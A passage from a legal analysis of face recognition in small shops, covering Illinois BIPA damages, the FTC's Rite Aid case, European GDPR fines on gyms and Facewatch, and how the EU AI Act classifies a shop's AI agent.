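The third row of the table is possible because the amendment covers collection and disclosure in separate subsections, and each allows one recovery. Benesch's *BIPA Game Changer* (2026) reads the limit as one recovery per person for each type of violation. The wording could allow further claims. Disclosure to a second supplier is not disclosure to "the same recipient", and a customer might argue that a door camera and a payment kiosk use different methods of collection. The amendment also does not address the duties on retention, profit and security.

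A court does not have to award the full amount. Under BIPA, a successful claimant "may" recover damages, and in *Cothron* the Illinois Supreme Court read this to mean that awards are probably discretionary. It saw no sign that legislators wanted to destroy businesses, and said a judge in a class action could choose a sum that deterred violations without ruining the defendant. Brennan read the words "at most" in the amendment as further support for this discretion.

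The BNSF case shows how much damages can change. The jury found 45,600 violations, one for each driver, and the judge awarded $5,000 per violation, a total of $228 million. After *Cothron* he withdrew the award and ordered a new trial on damages, and BNSF settled for $75 million.

Even if a judge used this discretion to reduce damages, a very small business could owe a lot. At $100 per person, the example shop would owe $200,000, a third of its annual turnover, plus the claimants' legal costs. It would also have to pay its own lawyers while it waited for the decision, unless an insurer covered them.

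### Whether private lawsuits deter small firms or ruin them

BIPA lets customers sue a business directly, so enforcement doesn't depend on a regulator. The UK's consumer regulator is unlikely to investigate a shop with four employees, but in Illinois a single customer with a lawyer can take such a shop to court. The law also seems to affect what companies sell in Illinois. Sony, for example, did not sell its robot dog Aibo there because it recognises faces.

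Clay and his fellow claimants argued that the 2024 amendment weakened this pressure, because a company could now keep breaking the law at no extra cost. They had a point about employees and regular customers, since once the example shop has unlawfully scanned a customer, her next 19 visits add nothing to the damages. But each new customer it scans adds at least $1,000, so a shop that keeps attracting new customers still has a strong reason to comply.

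Businesses objected mainly to the size of the awards. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and its Illinois counterpart jointly asked the court for permission to support Union Pacific in *Motion of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States*. Bloomberg Government's *Illinois’ Biometric Privacy Law Amendment Deemed Retroactive* (2026) estimated that the ruling could make a difference of millions or even billions of dollars. Lawyers also expect the ruling to reduce settlements, according to Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026).

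The largest payments have come from companies that can afford them. Lopez and Hasan count more than $800 million in settlements from Meta, Google and TikTok alone. Many other defendants are employers that used fingerprints or hand scans to record working hours, including two of the three companies in the *Clay* appeals.

Small firms do get sued under the Act. One early case was against Krishna Schaumburg Tan, a tanning salon franchisee that scanned customers' fingerprints for its membership system. The employer in the Pathfinder case ran a trampoline park. It is hard to tell from such cases how often small firms are sued, because published decisions seldom give a defendant's turnover and small firms have good reason to settle before a court issues a decision.

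The case for private lawsuits seems strongest where compliance is easy. Compass could have shown Bryant a notice and a consent button when she opened her account, and a small shop can do the same for payment by face. The threat of $1,000 per customer is a fairly good reason to spend an afternoon adding that screen. Face-recognition cameras at an open door have no such easy fix, and BIPA comes close to banning them in practice. A small shop can comply by not installing them, but an owner who trusts a supplier's assurances may not learn this until someone files a claim.

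A court order to stop scanning could protect visitors with less risk of bankrupting the shop. BIPA allows injunctions, and Barnes & Thornburg's *Seventh Circuit Rules BIPA Liability Limiting Amendment Applies Retroactively* suggests claimants may seek them more often now that damages are lower. The example shop would have to switch off its door cameras, and might also have to pay the claimant's legal fees. But with an injunction alone, the other 1,999 visitors would receive nothing for the scans the shop had already taken.

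## Face matching without safeguards: the US case against Rite Aid

BIPA makes a shop liable for scanning people's faces without consent, so the shop owes the same damages whether or not its cameras recognise them correctly. The best-known federal case on face recognition in shops is about wrong matches. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using the technology so carelessly that its staff treated innocent customers as thieves.

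Rite Aid settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. The company said it "fundamentally" disagreed with them, according to the journalist Alder. It described the system as a pilot in a small group of stores and said it had ended the pilot before the FTC began investigating.

### From a photograph to a confrontation

According to the complaint by the FTC (2023), Rite Aid used face recognition from 2012 to 2020, mostly in and around large cities. Two suppliers provided the technology, which worked as follows:

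1. Rite Aid or a supplier added a person to the watchlist, usually because staff suspected them of a crime in a store. The photograph might come from a security camera, an employee's phone or a driving licence. Rite Aid told security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible", and the list grew to at least tens of thousands of people.
2. Cameras captured the faces of customers in the store, and the software compared them with the list.
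3. If a match scored above a threshold that Rite Aid had chosen with its suppliers, the software sent an alert to employees' phones. The alert showed both photographs and an instruction, but generally not the score, so staff could not tell a strong match from a marginal one.
4. An employee who believed the match was supposed to follow the instruction. For most people on the list, that meant asking them to leave and calling the police if they refused.

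Rite Aid did not tell customers about the system, and it instructed employees not to reveal it.

The software produced thousands of false alerts. Over five days, one photograph set off more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores across the country. Staff in the Bronx added another photograph in May 2020, and by July it had set off more than 1,000 alerts, over 99% of them in or near Los Angeles. It accounted for nearly 5% of all Rite Aid's alerts in that period, which implies a total of more than 20,000.

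Employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match, and her mother said she missed work because her daughter was so distraught. In another store, the software matched a Black woman with a photograph of what employees described as "a white lady with blonde hair". Employees called the police and asked the woman to leave before they realised the mistake. Some other customers left without medicines they needed, and staff accused others of theft in front of their children or colleagues.

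The FTC alleged that women and Black, Asian and Latino customers were especially likely to suffer such harm, partly because of where Rite Aid put the cameras. White people were the largest group in the areas around roughly 80% of its stores, but around only about 40% of the stores that used face recognition.

### What Rite Aid failed to check

Most of the complaint concerns what Rite Aid did to prevent, notice and correct wrong matches.

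Rite Aid never tested the software's accuracy. One supplier's contract disclaimed all responsibility for misidentification, and Rite Aid did not ask that supplier for any test results. It ran a trial in a few stores without measuring the rate of false alerts. When it changed suppliers, it again did not ask for test results, although by then it knew, or should have known, about the problem of false alerts. An internal presentation in favour of expanding the system listed only one risk, "[m]edia attention and customer acceptance".

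The photographs were poor partly for technical reasons, but Rite Aid also did not enforce its rules on lighting, angle and facial expression. An employee told a supplier that most of the images its cameras captured for the list were inadequate. Many of the incidents happened at night, when the cameras worked worst.

Staff were supposed to receive one or two hours of training, but Rite Aid rarely checked that they had. The training materials covered how to use the app and add people to the list, but barely mentioned false matches. When the instructions in an alert were only to observe someone or offer customer service, employees more often recorded asking the person to leave.

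Rite Aid also kept no proper record of errors. Its original system had no way of recording what happened after an alert. The later one did, but between December 2019 and July 2020 employees left about two thirds of alerts without a recorded outcome. The company therefore could not calculate its error rate, and the complaint doesn't give one either. Rite Aid also left photographs on the list after they had caused repeated false alerts.

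A small shop could avoid most of these failures with little effort by refusing blurred photographs, recording the outcome of every alert and deleting any entry that had caused two false alerts. Testing is harder, but a few friends of the owner could walk past the cameras several times to see whether the system wrongly matched them to someone on the list. Finding no errors in such a small test would not rule out an error rate of one in a thousand.

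### Why a rare error still matters

At the assumed rate of one false alarm per thousand visits, the example shop gets about 40 wrong alerts a year. Suppose also that banned people make ten of its 40,000 visits and the system catches nine. The shop then receives 49 alerts, of which nine are right:

9 ÷ (9 + 40) = 18%

The system is right about 99.9% of innocent visits, but more than four in five of its alerts point to the wrong person. Innocent visits outnumber banned ones by about 4,000 to one, so a 0.1% error rate produces about four false alerts for every visit by a banned person.

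Britain's National Physical Laboratory reported much lower error rates in 2023 for the live face recognition used by police in London and South Wales. In its tests, volunteers mixed with members of the public walking past police cameras. With 10,000 faces on the watchlist and the usual match threshold, the system recognised 89% of the volunteers on the list and wrongly matched about one passer-by in 6,000. With 1,000 faces on the list, wrong matches fell to about one in 60,000.

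| Rate of wrong matches | Wrong alerts a year in the example shop | Right alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (assumed) | 40 | 9 | 18% |
| 1 in 6,000 (police test, 10,000 faces) | About 7 | 9 | 57% |
| 1 in 60,000 (police test, 1,000 faces) | Fewer than 1 | 9 | 93% |

On these figures, a small shop with its own short watchlist could do fairly well, and newer software may do better, but only if the shop's photographs, cameras and threshold are comparable to those the police used. When the laboratory lowered the threshold, the software made more wrong matches, disproportionately of Black people. A shop that copies blurred stills from a ceiling camera, or subscribes to a list of thousands of strangers, can expect more wrong alerts than it would get from the same software with a few good photographs.

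### Deception and unfairness

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits deceptive or unfair practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that customers cannot reasonably avoid, and benefits to customers or competition do not outweigh that injury.

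Jenner & Block's *FTC Signals Greater Scrutiny of Biometric Information and Technologies* summarises the FTC's May 2023 policy statement on how it would apply this law to biometrics. Seven months after issuing the statement, the FTC accused Rite Aid of unfairness but not deception, even though the company had hidden the system from customers. A shop can therefore break the law without making any claim about its cameras.

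The injury was less clearly substantial than it may seem. Under the FTC's 1980 policy on unfairness, emotional harm alone is not usually enough to count as substantial injury, and much of what Rite Aid's customers described was humiliation. But some also left without medicines, and others faced searches, police calls and the risk of wrongful arrest. In the example shop, a customer who is refused entry at midnight and buys her milk elsewhere has lost very little. The FTC can add up small harms to many people, but 40 people a year is not many.

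Rite Aid's customers did not know about the face recognition system, so they could hardly avoid it. A sign on the door would help a shop's defence, because people who object to face recognition could go elsewhere. It would help less against a claim about false matches, because customers can't know whether they resemble someone on the watchlist. It would also help less if the nearest other shop were miles away, because customers could not easily go there instead.

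The FTC dealt with benefits in a single sentence and gave no figures. Less theft benefits the shop, and might benefit customers through lower prices or safer stores. If each of the nine correct alerts in the example shop prevented a $50 theft, the system would save $450 a year, minus what it cost. A chain with serious violence in its stores could make a better case, but it would still have to explain why it could not get the same benefits with better photographs, testing and training. The FTC objected to using the system without reasonable precautions, not to face recognition itself.

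### What the order banned and required

A federal judge entered the settlement as an order on 26 February 2024, according to the FTC's *In the Matter of Rite Aid Corporation*. The order bans Rite Aid for five years from using face recognition for security or surveillance, in its stores or online. Rite Aid also had to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms it had developed from them, and tell other companies that had received the images to do the same.

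The order allows Rite Aid to use other automated biometric systems, such as voice recognition, under certain conditions. According to the FTC's guidance to businesses, Rite Aid must have solid proof that a system is accurate before using it and must shut it down if errors contribute to a risk of harm. Signs must give customers the chance to leave before the system records them. Rite Aid must also notify people in writing when it adds them to a list or acts against them because of a match. The FTC adds that the company must investigate complaints and answer them in writing.

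Rite Aid paid no fine, according to Mayer Brown's *More Than a Ban on Facial Recognition Use* (2023), even though the FTC also accused it of breaching a 2010 order on data security. Its customers received no compensation from the case either. The Supreme Court had ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) that the FTC cannot recover money for consumers in this type of lawsuit, as Privacy + Security Academy's *FTC Privacy Enforcement in 2026 and Beyond* (2026) explains. A customer who wants compensation for a wrongful search has to bring her own claim under another law, because the FTC Act gives her no private right of action.

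### When the door acts on the alert

Rite Aid told employees to act only if they believed the match was right. This was a weak safeguard, but the employees who called the police on the Black woman eventually looked at the photograph and saw the mistake. If the example shop connected its cameras directly to the door lock or the checkout, all 40 wrong alerts would lead to wrong refusals. But the system would do only what the owner had set it to do, whereas some Rite Aid employees threw people out when they should only have watched them.

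Without staff, the shop would also lose its main way of discovering errors. Rite Aid knew about thousands of false alerts because employees had labelled them "Bad Match". A customer who is wrongly locked out may assume the shop is closed, and the system would record a successful refusal. The shop would need at least a notice on the door explaining the refusal and giving a number to call.

What the customer could claim depends on what the system did to her. The ordinary rules differ between states, but in outline they are these:

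| What happens | Possible claim | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The door stays shut, or the checkout refuses the sale | Discrimination, if the system fails more often for people of her race or sex | A shop can usually turn customers away for any reason that isn't discriminatory, and many laws require intent |
| The door locks with her inside | False imprisonment | Most states let shops briefly detain suspected thieves on reasonable grounds |
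| A screen or loudspeaker announces that she is a banned thief | Defamation | Someone else must have seen or heard it, and she may have to prove that the shop was careless |
| The shop ignores repeated false alerts and she suffers harm | Negligence | Courts often refuse damages for distress alone |

A shopper flagged by the system has the strongest case if the shop locks her in. An alert that is right 18% of the time gives the shop little reason to suspect her. Even a correct match shows only that the shop has banned her, not that she has stolen anything today. In California, the shop could not defend itself by arguing that the AI locked the door autonomously.

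If the door merely stays shut, she may have no useful claim outside Illinois. The Spokesman-Review's *About face* (2026) describes a building in Spokane that scans the face of everyone who walks in, and calls the technology "virtually unregulated" in Washington State. Customers could try more general state laws, but businesses will contest that. Amazon and Ring, for example, argue that the claimants suing them have not shown that the companies processed their faces, and that broad state laws cannot create biometric claims that legislators never authorised (Kimery, 2026, *Amazon and Ring seek dismissal of Familiar Faces biometric privacy lawsuit*).

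The example shop can avoid most of this risk because it gets only forty-nine alerts a year, about one a week, and a person could compare the two photographs in less than a minute. If an alert comes at 2 a.m., the shop could let the visitor in and have someone check the match in the morning. A few banned people would get in, but nobody would be locked out or in by mistake.

### Would the FTC pursue a shop with four employees?

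The FTC Act has no size threshold, so the same tests apply to the example shop as to Rite Aid. The settlement shows what the FTC considered unfair, but it doesn't bind courts in later cases. A small shop that could afford to go to court might argue that its customers' injuries were too minor to meet those tests.

The FTC also chooses its cases, and Rite Aid was an obvious choice because it had used the system for years, was already under an FTC order and had been investigated by Reuters in 2020. A shop with 40 wrong alerts a year would probably never come to the agency's attention.

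But being small does not guarantee that. Retail & Consumer Products Law's *FTC Updates* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the FTC reached a $4 million settlement with Manchester City Nissan, a car dealership, over unauthorised fees. The sum is more than six times the example shop's annual turnover. Unauthorised fees cause identifiable losses, though, whereas a customer wrongly turned away because of a face match may not know why.

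Since Rite Aid, the FTC has also pursued a supplier of face recognition, IntelliVision. In December 2024 it accused the company of deception for claiming that its software had no racial or gender bias (Faegre Drinker, *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies*, 2025). IntelliVision said it had trained the software on millions of faces, but it had used images of about 100,000 people, according to Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC*. In January 2025 the FTC announced a final order that bars the company from misrepresenting the software's accuracy. Cases against suppliers may help small shops more than cases against shops, because few owners can check a supplier's claims themselves.

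The FTC now has two members, both Republicans, according to American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. In August 2026 it announced that it would no longer bring claims based on a practice's unequal effects on different groups, or treat discrimination as an unfair practice. State authorities and private claimants can still bring such claims where state law allows, according to Cooley's *FTC Is Latest Federal Agency to End Disparate Impact Claims*. The FTC modified three earlier settlements under the new policy, but not Rite Aid's.

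The change would probably remove the allegations about race and sex from a similar complaint today. The main charge could survive without them, because stopping and searching an innocent child can be an unfair practice whatever her race. It is less clear that the FTC would bring it. Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence* describes a review of past orders to find any that "unduly burden AI innovation". In September 2026 the agency also withdrew a policy statement on health apps, partly to avoid unnecessary guidance, according to the FTC's *Rescission of Policy Statement*. Its 2023 statement on biometrics appears to remain in place, but a small shop that ignores it is less likely to face FTC action than when Rite Aid settled.

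## Face recognition in small European businesses: data protection decisions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, prohibits firms from using biometric data to identify people unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. The prohibition applies to firms of any size, and the UK kept it after leaving the EU. A European data protection authority can enforce it without showing that anyone was injured or misidentified, whereas the FTC had to allege that Rite Aid's cameras injured customers.

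Each country's data protection authority investigates complaints and can fine firms or order them to stop. Several of the clearest decisions concern gyms, which, like the example shop, want to use biometrics to let the right people in without paying someone to stand at the door.

### Gyms that asked for a face or a fingerprint

Supera, a Spanish chain of fitness centres, made face recognition the only way to enter. According to El Cronista's *Multan con mas de 90000 euros a una cadena de gimnasios*, the company wrongly believed that a facial pattern was not personal data. ECIJA's *The use of biometrics and data protection* (2025) describes what seems to be the same case, in which a sports centre argued that its system produced only a "mathematical algorithm" that could not identify anyone. That defence is weak, because a face template only works at a turnstile if it can tell one member from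 another.

Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, found in June 2025 that Supera lacked a sufficient legal basis for using the data. GDPR Enforcement Tracker's *ETid 2747* also lists breaches of the articles on informing people and on assessing risks in advance. MLex's *Fitness company Sidecu pays Spanish GDPR fine* (2025) reports that the fine was reduced from €160,000 to €96,000 because the company paid voluntarily.

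The Macro Fit gyms in the Canary Islands fared better with a different design. The four companies that ran them, one of which had a single gym, together averaged more than 20,000 members. In March 2024, a member complained that he had to give a fingerprint to get in. The companies told the AEPD that they stored the fingerprint only on a card or wristband carried by the member. The reader at the turnstile compared the finger with that one record and kept nothing. The AEPD closed the case without a fine, according to its *Resolución de archivo de actuaciones*.

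In Italy, the best-known decisions concern staff. Workers at a waste site in Ardea, near Rome, complained in 2022 that they had to scan their faces to enter and to prove they were at work (Garante Privacy, 2024). They argued that less invasive methods would have been enough, according to a companion decision (Garante Privacy, 2024). The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, fined five companies and ordered them to delete the data.

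| Business | What it did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Supera, a Spanish gym chain | Made face recognition the only way in | €160,000, cut to €96,000 |
| Metropolitan, a Spanish gym chain | Used face recognition | €27,000 |
| Macro Fit, a group of gyms | Stored fingerprints only on members' own cards | No fine |
| Five companies at the Ardea waste site | Scanned workers' faces | Between €2,000 and €70,000 each |

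The Metropolitan figure comes from apd.cat's *160,000 euros*. Two of the Ardea fines were under €6,000, so authorities pursue small cases and impose smaller penalties in them.

### Consent, alternatives and necessity

The GDPR treats biometric data used to identify someone as a "special category", alongside data on health, religion and political opinions. Article 9 generally prohibits processing such data, with exceptions that William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Key GDPR Proposals* (2025) sets out. For most small businesses, the only realistic exception is the customer's explicit consent.

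Consent is explicit if the customer makes a clear statement, for instance by ticking a box that says how the shop will use her facial data. Walking past a sign is not enough. Consent must also be free, meaning that she can refuse or later withdraw it without losing out. Facua, a Spanish consumer group, argued that Supera's members could not have consented freely even if the chain had asked them, since anyone who refused could not get in. A gym gives members a real choice if it offers a card or a code on the same terms, but the choice is less free if the code costs an extra €5 a month.

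Even with consent, the firm has to show that it needs the biometric data and that nothing less intrusive would work about as well. Macro Fit said it had introduced fingerprints after numerous security problems and wanted to stop members from sharing cards. But the gyms' new owner planned to replace the system with a QR code that the member's phone generates minutes before entry, and the one gym not included in the sale set a date to do the same. Members could still lend their phones to friends, but the planned change suggests fingerprints were convenient rather than necessary.

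A firm that uses face recognition at the door will normally have to write this reasoning down in advance, in a data protection impact assessment. In it, the firm describes the system and its purpose, tests whether it is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks to people and how it will reduce them. ECIJA's *Resolución sancionadora de la AEPD por uso de datos biométricos* describes a €365,000 fine on an employer that used fingerprints to record working hours. The employer had assumed in its assessment that verification, which compares a finger with one stored record, did not involve special category data. The AEPD disagreed, and also found that the employer had not genuinely tested whether the system was necessary.

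ECIJA complains that the authority never said whether the employer's system could be lawful. The employer got six months to correct the failings, though a proper assessment might have shown that it should remove the readers. An owner can learn from the decision which document was missing, but not whether to buy the equipment.

### The shop answers for its supplier

Under the GDPR, the controller is the business that decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor is a company that handles the data on its behalf. The example shop is the controller because it decides to put cameras at the door and chooses whom to ban, even if its camera supplier chose every setting and stores every template. The shop and the supplier need a written contract that limits the supplier to acting on the shop's instructions.

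The shop is therefore mainly responsible if the supplier's system is unlawful. According to apd.cat, the EU's Court of Justice has held that a controller is responsible for what a processor does with data on its behalf, but not if the processor uses the data for its own purposes. A supplier that secretly used shoppers' faces to train its software would be responsible for doing so, though the shop would probably share responsibility if it had agreed to this in return for a discount.

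### Paying by face and scanning everyone

A shopper who enrols to pay by face can give valid consent under the GDPR on much the same screen that would satisfy BIPA, provided she can still pay by card. The GDPR also requires the business to design the system properly, even when the shopper has consented.

Garante Privacy (2025) examined a system at Milan's Linate airport that let passengers board using face recognition. The decision relies on an opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities. According to that opinion, an airport may not keep passengers' face templates in a central database to identify them unless each template is encrypted with a key that only the passenger holds.

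The opinion is about airports, but a shop would find it hard to justify a central database of faces for everyday purchases such as milk. The example shop's kiosk needs such a database if it recognises anyone who looks at it. Storing each customer's template on their own phone would avoid the problem. Many phones already check their owner's face before paying, without sending the shop any biometric data, which makes it harder still to argue that the shop needs its own system.

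The shop can't rely on consent for its door cameras. As in Illinois, people walk in without agreeing to anything, and if the shop offered a way in without face recognition, banned people could choose it too. The shop would need a different exception, such as a law that permits the processing for reasons of substantial public interest.

Spain's AEPD found no such law when the supermarket chain Mercadona used face recognition to detect people whom courts had banned from its shops. Mercadona paid a fine of €2.52 million in 2021. Its watchlist was based on court orders, which most small shops would not have. The GDPR also restricts private records of criminal offences, so a list of suspected thieves needs its own legal basis.

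UK law is more permissive. The ICO's *Facial Recognition Technology (FRT) and surveillance* says a firm needs both a lawful basis and a special category condition, and that some of these conditions depend on further rules in a UK statute. One such condition covers preventing or detecting unlawful acts, if the processing is necessary for reasons of substantial public interest and asking for consent would defeat the purpose. This is largely why British shops can scan everyone at the door while Spanish shops generally can't.

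### Facewatch and the shared watchlist

Facewatch sells British shops a subscription to face recognition. Cameras scan people as they come in, and the system alerts staff if someone matches a "subject of interest". Shops can also receive alerts about people other subscribers have reported. *Shoppers Falsely Accused of Stealing by Stores Using AI Facial Recognition Tech* (Carroll, 2026) lists Sainsbury's, B&M, Home Bargains and Spar among the users. Many Spar shops belong to independent owners, so the service isn't only for large chains.

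Biometric Update's *Facewatch facial recognition declared compliant with UK data protection law* reports that in 2023 the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, concluded that Facewatch had a legitimate purpose in detecting and preventing crime. Facewatch had made changes, including more signs and a smaller pool of offenders. Biometric Update's *Missing the mark on messaging about retail facial recognition use sparks backlash* reports that the ICO soon added that it had not given "blanket approval" and asked the company to stop using its logo in promotional material. Shops that subscribe to Facewatch still have to justify their own cameras.

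Nearly 400 shops used the service at the time. In October 2025 it sent 49,372 alerts, 75% more than a year earlier, according to Biometric Update's *Human error blamed for false accusation at retailer using facial recognition*.

Face recognition in shops has also affected some innocent people. SmarterArticles' *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026) describes how staff at a Sainsbury's in London approached Warren Rajah, took his shopping and told him to leave, although the system's alert was about someone else. To prove he was not on the watchlist, he had to send Facewatch his passport and a photograph of his face. Sainsbury's apologised and offered him a £75 voucher.

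Staff at a B&M in Cardiff told Byron Long in front of other customers that he was barred for stealing goods worth £75 on an earlier visit. Security footage showed that he had paid for a £7 packet of cat treats on that visit. B&M offered him a £25 voucher, which he refused.

The software seems to have worked as designed in both cases. In Rajah's case an employee confused two people, and in Long's the list contained a false entry. Facewatch claims 99.98% accuracy, but a face-matching figure can't measure either kind of mistake. If it meant that 99.98% of alerts were right, about ten of the roughly 50,000 alerts a month would still be wrong. Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, was in contact with 21 wrongly flagged people over a year, but that number includes only those who found the group.

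False entries may be the more serious problem, because a shared list can spread one shop's mistake to others. A former security guard said that shops had put innocent people on watchlists for "malicious reasons", according to Big Brother Watch's *Innocent people are being wrongly placed on facial recognition watchlists* (2026). The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and gives people the right to have errors corrected, but people can't use that right if they don't know they are on a list. A small shop that subscribes can't watch the footage behind an entry made in another town unless the supplier provides it.

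In Rajah's and Long's cases, Facewatch blamed human error. That may well be true, but the shop is still responsible for its employees and has to train them. Unlike an ordinary supplier, Facewatch is probably a controller too, because it runs a shared list and sets the rules for it. It would then have to answer for false entries alongside the shop that made them.

The ICO opened an investigation into B&M over Long's case, according to Shipton's *Information Commissioner probes facial recognition case where shopper was wrongly accused* (2026). Facewatch plans to alert police about four seconds after a flagged shopper enters, according to Stan's *Facewatch will alert UK police in seconds when you're flagged* (2026). If the watchlist entry were false, an innocent customer could face the police before anyone in the shop had looked at the footage.

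### When the door refuses someone by itself

If the example shop subscribed to such a list and connected it to the door lock, no employee could approach the wrong person, but nobody could question a false entry either. Article 22 of the GDPR deals with decisions of this kind. It gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them.

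Locking a door automatically in response to an alert is clearly an automated decision. It would still be one if an employee approved every alert without looking, because the employee must actually consider each case and be able to reach a different decision. The rules on automated decisions may also apply to the supplier. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A court could treat an alert the same way if shops turn away nearly everyone it identifies.

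It's harder to say whether the effect is significant. A refusal by one shop probably isn't significant if there are others nearby, but a shared watchlist that excluded someone from every subscribing shop in town might be. A failed face payment would rarely be significant if the customer could use her card.

If the effect is significant, an automatic lock is rarely lawful in the EU. Article 22 allows such decisions to use biometric data only if the person has explicitly consented or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. The firm is unlikely to get consent from a banned thief, and it hasn't asked the innocent woman who resembles him. Even under an exception, the firm needs safeguards, normally including a way for her to reach a person and contest the decision. The UK relaxed its version of Article 22 in a 2025 statute but kept strict limits on decisions that use special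 category data.

Having a person compare the photographs before the shop refuses anyone would also solve most of this problem. If the list is shared, that person should also see the evidence for the entry. Comparing photographs would not have helped Long, because he was the man in the picture.

### The fines, and what a small shop might pay

The GDPR's maximum fine for breaching Article 9 or Article 22 is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for a missing impact assessment is €10 million or 2%. The same limits apply to small firms. Four per cent of the example shop's turnover is €24,000, so its maximum fine for breaching either article is €20 million, about 33 times its annual turnover.

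No authority is likely to go anywhere near that figure, because fines must be proportionate. The European Data Protection Board's guidelines on calculating fines (2023) let authorities reduce the starting amount to between 0.2% and 0.4% for firms with a turnover of up to €2 million:

| Seriousness of the breach | Starting amount before the reduction | Starting amount for the example shop |
|---|---|---|
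| Medium | €2 million to €4 million | €4,000 to €16,000 |
| High | €4 million to €20 million | €8,000 to €80,000 |

The authority then adjusts the figure for the firm's conduct. The range fits the smaller Ardea fines fairly well. Supera's €96,000 fine would be 16% of the example shop's turnover, but Supera is much larger than the shop.

The AEPD imposed fines in 325 cases in 2025, averaging about €148,000, according to the accounting firm BDO. That average is misleading because a single fine of just over €10 million on the airport operator Aena accounts for about €31,000 of it. TodoAlicante (2025) reports that Aena had used face recognition for boarding when less intrusive methods were available, and that the AEPD also suspended the system until the company carried out an adequate impact assessment. An order to switch off newly bought cameras may hurt a small shop as much as the fine.

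The AEPD is also slow. BDO reports that the AEPD resolved 76% of cases in 2025, down from 96%, and that the authority blames a lack of inspection staff. In the Macro Fit case, the companies were still answering the AEPD's questions 17 months after the complaint.

Customers can claim compensation in court, including for distress, but they have to prove some damage. The Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a breach of the GDPR is not enough by itself. The 2,000 visitors who could each claim $1,000 from the shop in Illinois would mostly get nothing in Spain, unless they could prove that the cameras had harmed them.

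### Amendments that have not yet become law

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of changes called the Digital Omnibus. According to Mondaq's *Digital omnibus package*, it includes a new exception to Article 9 for confirming someone's identity, if the biometric data and the means of checking it remain under that person's sole control. This would suit a template stored on the customer's own phone, but would not help with door cameras or a central database of enrolled faces. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that European data protection bodies welcomed the exception but wanted the text to make clear that firms should use less intrusive methods where reasonable.

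The Digital Omnibus has not become law. The member states agreed their position in October 2026, and it allows biometric verification with new safeguards, White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Negotiations can start only once the European Parliament also has a position. The Commission also wanted to rewrite Article 22, but according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), a draft of the member states' text appeared to have dropped that change by March.

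A separate package, which is further along, would widen the exemption from the duty to keep records of how a firm uses personal data. The Parliament approved the wider exemption in late November 2026, but the member states still have to adopt it formally. Le Monde Informatique's *RGPD* (2026) reports that it would cover firms with fewer than 1,000 employees, except for their high-risk activities. The example shop could probably stop keeping these records for its ordinary sales, but would still need them for the cameras at its door.

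## What the EU AI Act asks of a small shop that uses an agent

The proposed changes to the GDPR are still under negotiation, but a companion law on AI has passed. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amends the AI Act of 2024 and has been in force since 27 July 2026. The AI Act applies whether or not a system handles personal data, so it covers an agent that sets milk prices as well as a camera that measures faces.

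The Act's requirements depend on what the system is for. It bans a few uses, sets heavy duties for a list of high-risk ones, and requires disclosure for systems that talk to people or generate content. It sets almost no duties for most other AI systems. The Act also divides duties between a system's provider and its deployer. The example shop is normally the deployer.

| What the shop uses AI for | Rule | Who has the duty | From when |
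|---|---|---|---|
| Answering customers and giving refunds | Reveal that the agent is AI (Article 50) | The provider | 2 August 2026 |
| Setting prices and taking card payments | No specific duty | Nobody | – |
| Any of these systems, as regards staff | Support AI literacy (Article 4) | The provider and the shop | 2 February 2025, reworded in July 2026 |
| Payment by face after the shopper enters a phone number | Verification, so not high-risk | Nobody | – |
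| Payment by face with no phone number | Doubtful | The provider and the shop, if high-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| Comparing visitors with a watchlist | High-risk | The provider and the shop | 2 December 2027 |

The shop has had to follow a specific rule for its chat window since August, but it has another year before its most intrusive system must comply. These dates come from the Act's consolidated text, which Eduverse reproduces in *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

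### Why the agent is usually not high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses of AI in eight areas, including biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the list is exhaustive. Selling groceries, answering complaints and paying refunds are not on it. The Act doesn't classify systems by how much they can do alone or how much they can spend, so an agent isn't high-risk just because it can send the shop's money to strangers.

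An AI system can also count as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product such as a lift. The 2026 amendments clarify that software used only for customer assistance, efficiency or convenience is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

According to the Commission's draft, a system's class depends only on its intended purpose, not on whether a human is involved. A supplier therefore can't avoid the high-risk rules just by adding a person who approves the output. Likewise, removing the last employee from the premises does not make the example shop's agent high-risk.

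An owner could still make the agent high-risk by giving it another job. The list includes assessing whether customers are creditworthy enough to pay later and screening job applicants, which Mona did for the café in Stockholm. Mona's recruitment would fall under the high-risk rules from December 2027, but its coffee orders would not.

Linking the agent to the cameras could have the same effect. The draft treats several components, expressly including agents, as one system when they serve a high-risk purpose together. The law firm Hogan Lovells expects this to dissuade suppliers from splitting up a system to keep parts of it outside the rules. If the example shop's agent refused to sell to anyone the cameras had matched with the watchlist, the agent would probably become part of a high-risk system.

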